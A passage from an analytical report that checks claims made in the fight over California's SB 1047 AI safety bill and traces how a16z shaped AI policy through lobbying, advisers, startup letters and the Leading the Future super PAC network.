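a16z's prediction that startups would eventually cross the threshold was better supported. At the firm's figure of 4.1-fold growth a year, the largest training runs double in about six months. xAI, then less than two years old, probably passed 10^26 operations with Grok 3 in early 2025. The firm's claim that early-stage startups "routinely" spent more than $100 million on training is much weaker, because its evidence was that many had raised that much money. A startup can spend $100 million on several models, salaries and offices rather than on one training run.

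In the June interview, Midha also wrongly called it an open question whether the $100 million included researchers' salaries or the cost of data. The bill's text counted only the cost of computation, at the average market price of cloud computing. Orrick (2024) quoted the same rule in July. The text was less clear about whether failed or earlier training runs counted.

Midha's interviewer said that a Macintosh G4 from the 1990s was powerful enough for the bill to treat it as a national security threat. This confuses a computer's speed with the total number of operations it performs. The G4 could perform about a billion operations a second, so it would have needed about three billion years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. In its letter, a16z made a better comparison, to 1990s export controls that limited computer speed and soon covered ordinary machines. That is a fair warning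 about fixed technical thresholds, but a smartphone running at the speed a16z cites would still take 200,000 years to reach the bill's threshold.

Y Combinator worried that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm or to "pedestrian software". The bill defined artificial intelligence broadly, but it imposed no duties for software that passed neither threshold.

a16z's complaint about the regulator was partly right. From 2027 a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed the computing thresholds. The firm claimed that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on this power, which was false. The office would have had to follow scientific evidence and recognised standards, consult the open-source community and leave the $100 million minimum alone. Since fine-tuning had no minimum cost, however, the office could have lowered that threshold until it covered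 much smaller companies.

### The kill switch and open-weight models

Y Combinator wrote that the "kill switch" and safety tests "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Midha predicted that American open-source research would be "completely crushed". Wiener replied that the shutdown requirement had always applied only to models within the developer's control.

The text of 5 June mostly supports him. As quoted in thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, it defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and its copies on computers "within the custody, control, or possession" of the original developer or of a company operating a computing cluster. The reference to cluster operators was awkward, because a stranger might run a downloaded model on rented computers. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that legislators had just added an exception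 meant to exclude models released under an open licence. The Chamber of Commerce complained, with some justice, that the exception was very hard to interpret.

The 20 June rewrite created a new ambiguity. It defined a full shutdown as stopping three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". a16z pointed out that the words about control appeared only in the third item, and concluded that developers would have to be able to shut down every covered model, including those they had given away.

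This reading conflicts with the bill's definition of a derivative, which included unmodified copies of a covered model. A copy that a stranger had downloaded therefore came under the third item, and the developer had to be able to shut down that copy only if the developer controlled it. The second item covered only the developer's own original. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection confirmed this intention in its analysis, telling open-source users that the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch. The claim that the shutdown clause would ban open-weight models was therefore false, although a16z had found a flaw in the drafting.

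a16z made two further claims about the clause. It said that developers would have to build a kill switch into every model, since they couldn't know before training whether a model was covered. But coverage depended on computing power and cost, which a company has to plan before it spends $100 million. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch like a back door in encryption. That would be a risk if the switch were inside the model. The committee had changed the definition so that developers could build the switch into the hardware that trained or ran the model instead.

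Open-weight developers had a better objection than the one about the kill switch. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to take reasonable steps to make sure that other people's modified versions wouldn't cause a catastrophe. The committee doubted whether anyone could do this. It noted that leaked figures put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, while OpenAI said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, which is one part in 65 million. Yet the original developer would have stayed responsible even for versions that others had fine-tuned with almost a third as much computation as the smallest covered model needed.

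The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, made this objection in an open letter. Wiener told Bloomberg Law in June that there was "more work to be done" on open source. It remains unclear whether the rule would have stopped any company from publishing a model. It would have prohibited releases that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and probably no model carried such a risk in 2024.

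### Whether companies would leave California

Y Combinator argued that companies outside California would be "free from this burden", creating "a massive incentive" to move. Midha expected most startups to relocate. Wiener answered that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state.

a16z's reply was accurate about the text. The definitions of "developer" and "person" contained no requirement that a company do business in California or have any other link with the state. Wiener was describing how he expected the bill to work and comparing it with California's privacy law, which does have such a test.

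But a16z's conclusion that companies could escape by moving doesn't follow from that gap. Courts generally presume that a state law applies only within the state's borders, so a judge would have had to decide which conduct took place in California. Selling access to a model in California might well have counted as conduct there, even if the company had trained the model in Texas. Duties that applied before training would have been harder to enforce. No court ruled on these questions because Newsom vetoed the bill.

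The firm also argues in its letter both that the bill unlawfully burdened interstate commerce and that it would not regulate developers outside the state. A lawyer can plead these as alternatives, but the less the bill affected out-of-state developers, the weaker the constitutional objection becomes.

The prediction is unresolved for large developers and false for most startups, which had no duties to escape. a16z cited indirect evidence: California's rank of ninth among states for new technology businesses in 2023, Tesla's and HP's moves to Texas, and Apple's decision not to offer some AI features in the EU. None of these was a response to an AI safety law, and Apple's decision concerned European competition rules.

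Wiener had contrary evidence. Bay Area companies raised more than $27 billion in 2023, over half of the world's venture funding for AI startups. This shows how attractive the region was, but not how a frontier developer would have reacted to SB 1047. SB 53 doesn't test the prediction either, because it is much less strict.

### Whether the state could sue only after a catastrophe

Wiener's letter also contains a factual error. To reassure startups about lawsuits, he wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

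The text in print that day allowed much earlier action. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction or a full shutdown in response to an "imminent risk or threat to public safety". The state could also seek civil penalties, apparently without having to show actual or imminent harm. In August, one of the bill's sponsors listed that requirement as a change. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* says developers could "now" face penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.

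Even the final bill let the state act before a critical harm occurred. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that fines depended on such a harm, but a court could order a negligent developer to change its conduct without one. Wiener's statement was false both before and after the amendments. It also undersold his own bill, since a safety law enforceable only after a disaster would do much less to prevent one.

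a16z was therefore right that SB 1047 created new civil liability for the companies it covered. Its explanation was less convincing. The firm argued that existing liability is small because software contracts usually prevent customers from suing over purely financial losses. But someone injured in an attack on a power grid has probably never signed a contract with the model's developer, and is claiming for more than lost money. Wiener was right that such a victim could already sue under ordinary negligence law.

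### Which complaints the August amendments met

The amendments of 15 August went a long way towards meeting the critics' legal objections, though a16z wasn't alone in raising them.

| Complaint | Change in August | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Officers could face prison over certificates | Perjury penalty removed | Yes |
| Cheap fine-tuning might fall under the bill | Permanent minimum of $10 million | Yes |
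| "Reasonable assurance" was vague and too strict | Replaced with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law | Mostly |
| A new office would have too much power | Office abolished, but an existing agency could still change the compute threshold | Partly |
| Competitors could obtain confidential reports | Companies could redact what they published | Mostly |
| Courts could order a model's shutdown or deletion | No longer named as remedies, but injunctions remained | Partly |
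| Developers would answer for other people's modifications | Only if their model caused or "materially enabled" the harm | Partly |
| The law should regulate uses, not models | None | No |

Lying would still have been illegal after the perjury penalty was removed. Companies would still have sent statements of compliance to the Attorney General, and existing law on false documents would have applied to those statements.

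The bill also kept the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. On 6 August, before the amendments, Fei-Fei Li wrote that this kill switch would "devastate the open-source community", as Lovely reports. But the bill's published text at the time already exempted copies of a model that the developer didn't control.

### The claim that researchers had "resolved" the black box problem

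In November 2023, a16z sent President Biden an open letter defending open-source AI. Safety advocates often call AI models black boxes, because nobody can follow how a model reaches its answers. The letter stated that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models". The firm used the same sentence in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. The letter's signatories included Andreessen, Horowitz, Yann LeCun, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen.

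The claim was false. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a model do. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". The book calls for very strict limits on AI, but the page's assessment is mainstream. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the same of his own company's models.

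In October 2023, a month before the letter, Anthropic published a method that separated the activity of 512 artificial neurons in a single-layer model into more than 4,000 features, many of which researchers could interpret. But the model was tiny compared with any commercial product.

In 2024 many models wrongly answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked inside a small Llama model as it made this mistake. Some of the most active parts usually responded to the September 11 attacks, or to dates or Bible verses, in which 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly. This was impressive progress for the field, but it explained only one error in one small model.

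Another error in the sentence is equating access with understanding. Publishing a model's weights helps outside researchers study it, but the weights are billions of numbers, and a researcher can have all of them without knowing why the model gave a particular answer.

The record supports reports that two of the people involved later admitted the error, though one admission is better documented. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Carmack as saying that he "hadn't proofread" the letter. He called the claim "clearly incorrect" but added that the issue didn't matter much to him. Martin Casado, the a16z partner, had made the same claim at a Senate forum. *If Anyone Builds It* and Lovely both report that he later conceded it was wrong, but neither quotes him, so it is less clear how much he took back.

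According to Lovely, Casado still had the claim pinned to his Twitter profile months after conceding the point, and neither he nor a16z answered a request for comment. If Anyone Builds It reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. Whether they were sincere is a separate question from whether the claim was true.

### The disputed meetings with Biden officials

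Andreessen said in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had described a plan to leave AI to a few large companies under government control. In his account, reprinted by the Media Research Center (2026), a conservative media watchdog, the officials said that AI would belong to "two or three big companies" in close partnership with the government, which would wrap them in a "cocoon" and protect them from competition. He also said officials had told him not to fund AI startups at all. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, revived the story in March 2026.

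Andreessen's account combines two claims that would need different evidence. An official might have predicted that only a few companies could afford to build frontier models, which was a common view in 2024. That is very different from telling investors that the government would not allow startups to exist, though someone already worried about regulatory capture could hear the prediction as a threat.

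Sam Altman, whose company would presumably have been one of the two or three companies to be protected, has disputed Andreessen's account. His denial is useful evidence about what OpenAI was told, but it can't show what officials said in meetings he didn't attend. He also had a reason to deny that the government was protecting his company, just as Andreessen had a reason to suggest it. No official has publicly confirmed the plan.

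The administration's public record offers some support for each side. An investor could reasonably have felt shut out, because the administration negotiated its voluntary safety commitments mainly with large companies and, in April 2024, appointed the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Anthropic to an advisory board on AI safety.

The Biden administration's formal policies don't look like steps towards the plan Andreessen described. Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed agencies to promote competition in AI and help small developers. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not to get a licence to build them. In July 2024, after the meetings, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. No federal rule barred anyone from funding an AI startup.

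This makes a settled policy against startups unlikely, but an official could still have said something close to what Andreessen reports. He is quoting from memory, has an interest in the story, and does not name the speaker in the passage. Without notes from the meetings or an account from someone else who was there, the claim remains unresolved.

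## How investors' arguments reach the public and lawmakers

Andreessen told his story about the Biden officials on podcasts, and Sacks later repeated it while advising Trump. A podcast is one channel of influence, meaning a route by which an argument, or money spent to promote it, reaches the people who make laws or elect those who do. Venture firms use channels of four broad kinds:

- Lobbying is direct contact with officials to influence a law or how they enforce it.
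- Public advocacy is an open attempt to persuade everyone else, for instance through articles, podcasts and signed letters.
- Astroturfing is advocacy whose organiser hides behind people who appear to be acting on their own.
- Election spending helps or harms candidates, who may remember it once they are in office.

Advocacy becomes astroturfing when its organisers conceal their role, not when it is well organised. If Y Combinator asks a hundred founders to sign a letter and puts its own name to it, a legislator can see who is behind it. A firm that paid a consultant to send a hundred letters from invented founders would be astroturfing, because the legislator would mistake the invented founders for real supporters.

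### A typology of industry influence

Most lobbying happens in private, so researchers often have to ask the people who see it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The lead author showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

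Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as policy that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. A law that companies lobbied for isn't capture if it serves the public. Their definition also covers companies weakening regulation, which Andreessen's version of the theory leaves out. Most of their interviewees were worried about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition.

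Investors' arguments reach officials either directly or through academics, journalists, private standards bodies or the public. The table lists donations and the six channels that interviewees named most often.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, events and trade associations | 13 |
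| Academic capture | Funding or promoting researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Using technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Political donations and favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

Two of the agenda-setting arguments that interviewees described are central to a16z's campaign. One is that regulation would make America lose its race with China, and the other is that the law should cover particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models.

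The counts measure what experts noticed, which may differ from what works. The sample was small and not random, and the study covered only harmful influence. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that they had.

The interviews also took place before the main fight over SB 1047 and before Leading the Future existed, which may explain why so few people named donations. One expert who did singled out a16z's 2023 announcement that it would fund candidates who shared its views and oppose those who didn't. According to that expert, many elected officials understood it as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If so, a16z was sending politicians a message before it had paid for any advertisements about AI.

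### Lobbying in Washington

American organisations that lobby the federal government must report each quarter what they spent and which subjects they raised, but not how much they spent on each subject. So nobody outside a16z can say how much of its lobbying concerned AI. Its registration in ProPublica's lobbying database also lists cryptocurrency, securities law, drug regulation and Medicare.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) spent $950,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.8 million in 2024 and $1.49 million in the first half of 2025, according to The American Bazaar, which took the figures from TechCrunch. That was unusually high for a venture firm. In the first half of 2025, General Catalyst spent $500,000 and Sequoia Capital $120,000. The National Venture Capital Association, which lobbies for the whole industry, spent $1.4 million, slightly less than a16z.

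A July 2026 profile of Andreessen by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that campaigns against corporate influence, puts the firm's lobbying spending at $6.24 million for 2023 to 2025. That implies about $3.5 million in 2025, nearly four times the 2023 figure. The firm spent another $660,000 in the first quarter of 2026. It paid five outside lobbying firms at least $1.76 million between 2023 and 2025, but the total probably already includes this money, since an organisation's own report should include what it pays outside lobbyists.

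Large technology companies spend far more on lobbying than a16z. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that eleven of them and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026. That is more than $230,000 a day, compared with about $7,300 a day for a16z in the first quarter. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending.

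Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The count is generous because it includes anyone whose disclosures mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres even once.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has better access than its spending would suggest. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), citing current and former aides, reports that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly call the firm before anyone else outside government when they consider a move on AI. Their contact is Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist.

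According to the Revolving Door Project, a former White House official told Bloomberg that McCune could veto any proposal on AI. That claim rests on one unnamed person's account, and no lobbyist has a formal veto. Bloomberg also reported that a16z influenced the contents of Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. A month before Trump signed it, Andreessen wrote on X, "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer."

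### Lobbying in the states

Some state records reveal more because they name the bills. The Revolving Door Project reports that in California, a16z paid the lobbying firm Axiom Advisors $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 for work that included opposing SB 1047. Since 2025, a16z has paid Axiom another $360,000 to lobby on AI. a16z opposed SB 53 and bills on copyright in training data, automated decisions and children's use of chatbots.

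In New York, a16z paid Patrick B. Jenkins & Associates $50,000 to lobby on the RAISE Act and another $20,000 in the first two months of 2026 for work on other AI bills. It has also hired lobbyists in Illinois and Texas.

Groups connected to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) took opposite sides on the Illinois frontier AI bill. The American Innovators Network, which a16z helped launch, criticised it. Build American AI supported it on X. That nonprofit is affiliated with Leading the Future, the super PAC that a16z's founders help fund. The journalist Ian Krietzberg suggested in Puck that a16z was trying to "hedge its bets".

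Another possible explanation is that Build American AI was following OpenAI's preference instead of a16z's. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also one of the super PAC's main donors, and OpenAI has endorsed the state frontier laws as a basis for a national standard. A group's position is therefore an unreliable guide to what any one of its funders wants.

### Testimony, letters and the firms' own media

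Venture firms also make their case on the record. a16z submitted written evidence to the House of Lords, and the General Catalyst director testified to Congress in May 2025. This is the easiest kind of influence to check, since anyone can read what the firm said and reply to it. Because a16z put the claim about black boxes in writing, researchers could show it was false.

Letters from startups are harder to interpret. During the fight over SB 1047, a16z and Y Combinator each gathered letters signed by more than a hundred startups, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Such a letter is useful evidence that many founders are worried, but not that each of them read the bill independently. An investor circulated the text, and a founder with ten employees is unlikely to have checked it against the bill's definitions. If the investor has misread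 a clause, every signatory may repeat the mistake, as happened with Y Combinator's claim about prison.

Some founders also have a reason to please the firm that asks them to sign, because they may need its money or introductions later. This makes the number of signatures less informative, though the founders' concern may still be sincere.

a16z can also reach the public without going through a newspaper. The website on which Andreessen and Horowitz published their political manifesto also offers newsletters, books and a podcast network. The firm published its interview with Midha there on 19 June 2024, before most people outside California politics had heard of SB 1047. No supporter of the bill took part, so nobody asked Midha which clause required developers to prove that a model couldn't possibly be dangerous.

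Outside podcasts vary in how much they challenge a guest. When Perault appeared on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz pressed him on pathogens and irreversible harms, so listeners heard both his argument and a weakness in it.

### Academics and think tanks

Perault holds several posts outside a16z. When he appeared on the Technology Policy Institute's podcast in February 2025, the host introduced him as:

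- a senior fellow at New York University's Center on Technology Policy
- a contributing editor at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security
- a board member of the North Carolina Institute of Technology Policy
- a fellow at the Abundance Institute, a think tank
- a fellow at the National Security Institute at George Mason University's law school

Perault had earlier run a technology policy centre at the University of North Carolina and worked at Facebook. The list of titles doesn't show that a16z bought anyone's support, because a former academic could easily have collected them before joining a company. The host also named Perault's employer at the start. A reader would have more reason to complain if he published an argument about AI law and gave only his university title.

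Perault's advocacy and academic research have different purposes. He told the podcast that everyone argues for evidence-based policy, and that a16z would be more effective "if we're marshaling evidence to support the ideas we have". That fairly describes advocacy, which starts with a conclusion and looks for support, whereas academic research is meant to leave the conclusion open until the evidence has been gathered.

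Companies can benefit from supporting academics who already agree with them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry groups can back people who sincerely hold convenient views, "rather than paying them to change their view". Suppose 20 researchers are evenly divided over a bill, and each would normally speak about it at one public event. If a firm pays for four extra events for each of the ten opponents, officials will hear from opponents five times as often as from supporters. Officials would then overestimate how many experts oppose the bill, even though every speaker was sincere.

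At a conference in December 2024, Casado shared a stage with Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who said there was "a madness about AI regulation" (Fortune, 2024). Song had co-written a proposal to base AI policy on scientific evidence, which Fei-Fei Li had also signed. Casado said he hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future. He may well want this, and it would also suit a16z, since officials are likely to trust a professor more than an investor.

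### Investors in government

Several people from a16z have taken government posts under Trump. The table lists their positions in mid-2026, mostly based on the Revolving Door Project's profile.

| Person | Role at a16z | Government post | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder | President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology; Defense Policy Board | Member of both |
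| Scott Kupor | Former managing partner | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | In office |
| Sriram Krishnan | Former general partner | Senior White House adviser on AI | Left in June, expected to continue as an outside adviser |
| Peter Bowman-Davis | Former engineering fellow | Acting chief AI officer at the health department | Left, and joined OpenAI in March |

These posts differ in how much they matter for AI safety regulation. Krishnan advised directly on AI policy. Kupor runs the agency that manages federal employees, and that agency has little to do with rules for frontier developers. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* reports that Andreessen joined the science council in March 2026. The council advises the president but makes no rules.

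Sacks, who co-chairs the council, is a venture capitalist from another firm. He also backs Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that plans to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

Andreessen was influential before he had any formal role. In December 2024 he said he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, helping the incoming administration with appointments and policy.

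A government that regulates AI needs advice from people who understand the industry, and few such people lack a financial stake in it. The public can take an adviser's interests into account only if it knows what they are. In *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a16z has billions of dollars at stake in decisions that the Defense Policy Board helps shape, and that Andreessen's financial disclosure is not public.

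### How one argument travelled during the SB 1047 campaign

In the summer of 2024, a16z, senior Democrats in Congress, and a famous scientist all argued that SB 1047 would damage open-source AI or the startups that depend on it. Some links between them are on record, but others are guesses based on who spoke first.

In June, a16z argued in an open letter that California's SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment, according to a Fortune report the following month. The firm also launched a website, stopsb1047.com, where it warned that the bill would let China take the lead and gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Y Combinator organised its own letter from startups. Both firms presented themselves as defenders of small companies, but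 both also owned stakes in OpenAI, according to Transformer.

a16z was paying Axiom Advisors in Sacramento. Jason Kinney co-founded Axiom in 2019, according to Capitol Weekly. He was also a friend and political adviser of Governor Newsom, and Newsom attended Kinney's birthday dinner at an expensive restaurant in November 2020, during the pandemic. The Los Angeles Times article *Newsom's friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020) describes concern that companies were paying Kinney's firm to influence a governor he also advised.

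Lovely writes that a16z hired one of Newsom's closest advisers. The payments and the friendship are on record, but the payments don't show whether Kinney himself ever discussed SB 1047 with the governor.

Li's opposition was public by mid-July, when Fortune listed her among the bill's critics. On 6 August she made her case in a Fortune commentary, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*. The short biography above the article described her as a computer scientist and "Godmother of AI" but did not mention World Labs, the startup a16z had invested in. The California Chamber of Commerce repeated her warnings the next day in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*.

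In mid-August, eight House Democrats from California urged Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, then called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Fortune described Pelosi and the eight members as siding with Li, whom Pelosi cited in her statement. Lovely reports that a16z encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill.

| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
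| a16z to the website and its form letter | Press reports that the firm launched the site | Documented |
| Y Combinator to the startup letter | Y Combinator organised it | Documented |
| a16z to Axiom Advisors | Record of payments | Documented |
| Kinney to Newsom, on this bill | Their friendship and Kinney's role as adviser | Inferred |
| a16z to World Labs | The firm's investment | Documented |
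| The investment to Li's article | The order of events | Inferred |
| Li's article to the Chamber of Commerce | The Chamber quoted it a day later | Documented |
| Li to Pelosi | Pelosi cited her | Documented, though Pelosi may have opposed the bill already |
| a16z to members of Congress | Lovely's report | Reported by a critic of the firm |

The evidence is weakest for the link between a16z's investment and Li's article, the link that the firm's critics find most suspicious. The investment gave her a reason to see the bill as the firm did, but she also had other reasons. Universities can rarely afford to train large models, so they depend on open-weight ones for research. No evidence has emerged that a16z asked her to write the article or saw it in advance. Still, Fortune's readers would have been better informed if the biography had mentioned her company.

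The members of Congress also had their own reasons. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who both opposed the bill, represent parts of Silicon Valley, so they would have heard from founders and technology companies without a16z's help. Pelosi represents San Francisco, where many AI startups are based.

At the December 2024 conference, Casado said that a venture capitalist clearly has a bias and so should be a voice in such debates but not lead them. Yet Fortune quotes him as saying of SB 1047, "I was actually driving the conversation." This is his own estimate of his importance, but it contradicts the idea that investors merely joined a movement started by academics and small startups.

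### Leading the Future and its donors

a16z and Brockman launched Leading the Future in August 2025 with a promise of $100 million. The other early backers included the investor Ron Conway, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity, according to Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*. Two political consultants run it. Zac Moffatt comes from Republican campaigns, while Josh Vlasto has worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo.

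The model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that Vlasto had also represented. Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent heavily against politicians who favoured strict rules, and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. The Revolving Door Project reports that a16z gave Fairshake and its affiliates $47 million for the 2024 elections and $47.5 million for the 2026 elections.

Leading the Future is a network of several organisations:

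- Leading the Future itself, a super PAC that collects donations and passes money to the others
- Think Big, a super PAC that supports and opposes candidates in Democratic primaries
- American Mission, which does the same in Republican primaries and has a separate state-level committee in Florida
- Build American AI, a nonprofit that campaigns on policy and doesn't have to publish its donors
- Building the Future, a newer super PAC that promotes data centres

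In the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future sent $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission and $3 million to the Florida committee, according to Axios. Separate committees let the network campaign as a supporter of each party. A Democratic voter who sees a Think Big advertisement cannot easily tell that the same donors are helping Trump's allies elsewhere.

The network announced in April 2026 that it had raised more than $140 million, but the filings show about $76 million. The super PAC and its affiliates reported raising $50.8 million by the end of 2025, including $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The two men gave another $25 million in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).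 The rest of the announced total may consist of pledges or of gifts to the nonprofit, which the public can't check.

About $50 million of that $76 million came from Andreessen and Horowitz, and $25 million came from Brockman and his wife, Anna. The network's startup backers contributed very little by comparison. The Revolving Door Project lists $25 million from Andreessen and a separate $50 million from a16z, but this probably counts Andreessen's share twice.

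Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It also reports that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI's staff protested, and that an aide said Conway regretted contributing.

Election spending is by far a16z's largest channel of influence. The founders' $50 million, the firm's $47.5 million to Fairshake for 2026, and $12 million from the firm and its founders to Trump's super PAC total about $110 million. That is more than 17 times what the firm spent on federal lobbying from 2023 to 2025, although much of the election spending concerned cryptocurrency. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million on the midterms.

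### What the advertisements are about

The network openly aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them, as Stan (2026) describes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. However, its election advertisements are often about other issues.

The network's main target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. By mid-October, it had spent $8.2 million against him, of the $28.4 million it had spent in total, according to Hashim and Irwin. Its advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to the federal immigration agency, ICE. This was a good way to damage him in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, but it had nothing to do with AI safety. One of the super PAC's early backers had also co-founded Palantir. In Republican primaries, the network's advertisements have often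 stressed support for Trump and border security.

This tactic makes sense because few people choose a candidate based on compute thresholds, and many who care about AI want more regulation. But it means election spending doesn't spread the arguments about startups, China or state laws to voters. The message is for other politicians, who can see what happened to the RAISE Act's author and may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the risk.

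Late in the campaign, the network's spending also departed from its original purpose. According to Hashim and Irwin, the network spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

In October 2025, Build American AI set out to spend millions of dollars promoting the industry's position on regulation. Wired reported in May 2026 that the nonprofit was paying influencers on TikTok and elsewhere to present Chinese AI as a threat. Such posts are ordinary advertising if the influencers tell viewers who is paying, but much closer to astroturfing if they don't, because viewers will take a paid message for a personal opinion.

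In a clearer case the following month, The Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies, traced several fake social media accounts to Build American AI. One of them, "JonathanDoomer", posed as an opponent of AI and posted pro-China views and memes that encouraged violence. Astroturfing usually involves inventing supporters for a cause, but this account was a fake opponent whom readers would find repellent. Build American AI said the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy, which is not a denial that they were its own.

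By September the subject had shifted to data centres, which many communities had begun to oppose. Moore reported that a nonprofit backed by Andreessen and Brockman had $50 million to campaign for new data centres, starting in three closely contested states.

### The payments through Delaware companies

Super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) who funds them and whom they pay. Leading the Future's network has made its payments hard to trace. It sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. American Mission used Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big used Lantern Production Consultants.

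If a super PAC pays an advertising agency $1 million directly, it lists the agency in its report. If it pays a new company that then pays the agency, it lists only the new company, and the public can't see who made or placed the advertisements or what each firm charged. This arrangement doesn't hide who gave the super PAC the money.

The payments through Delaware could account for most of the network's known election spending. By late October, it had spent about $27.4 million on primaries and $7.4 million on the general election.

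The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC in May 2026 that the practice broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment. A campaign may lawfully hire a company that hires others, so the complaint probably depends on whether the Delaware companies did real work or existed only to pass money along. The Campaign Legal Center made a similar complaint about Trump's 2020 campaign, which had paid hundreds of millions of dollars through a company called American Made Media Consultants. The commissioners split evenly on whether to pursue that complaint, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the arrangement was legal.

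## Whether the lobbying changed laws, elections or opinion

Lobbying has influenced a law if the law would have been different without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the evidence is always indirect. Payments and meetings show that a firm tried to change a bill, and what happened to the bill shows whether the firm got what it wanted, but the firm might have got the same result without lobbying.

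Influence is also a matter of degree. Suppose a governor is 60 per cent likely to veto a bill, and a firm's lobbying raises that to 75 per cent. If he vetoes it, the chance that the lobbying made the difference is 15 in 75, or one in five, assuming the lobbying could only have pushed him towards a veto. The lobbying made the veto more likely, but it would be wrong to say that the firm killed the bill.

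Influence is harder to measure when several groups want the same thing. If any one of four companies could have secured the veto alone, the governor would still have vetoed the bill if one of them had stayed silent, but would have signed it if all four had. An industry can therefore have great influence even when no single company changed the outcome.

### Why agreement with a lobby is not proof

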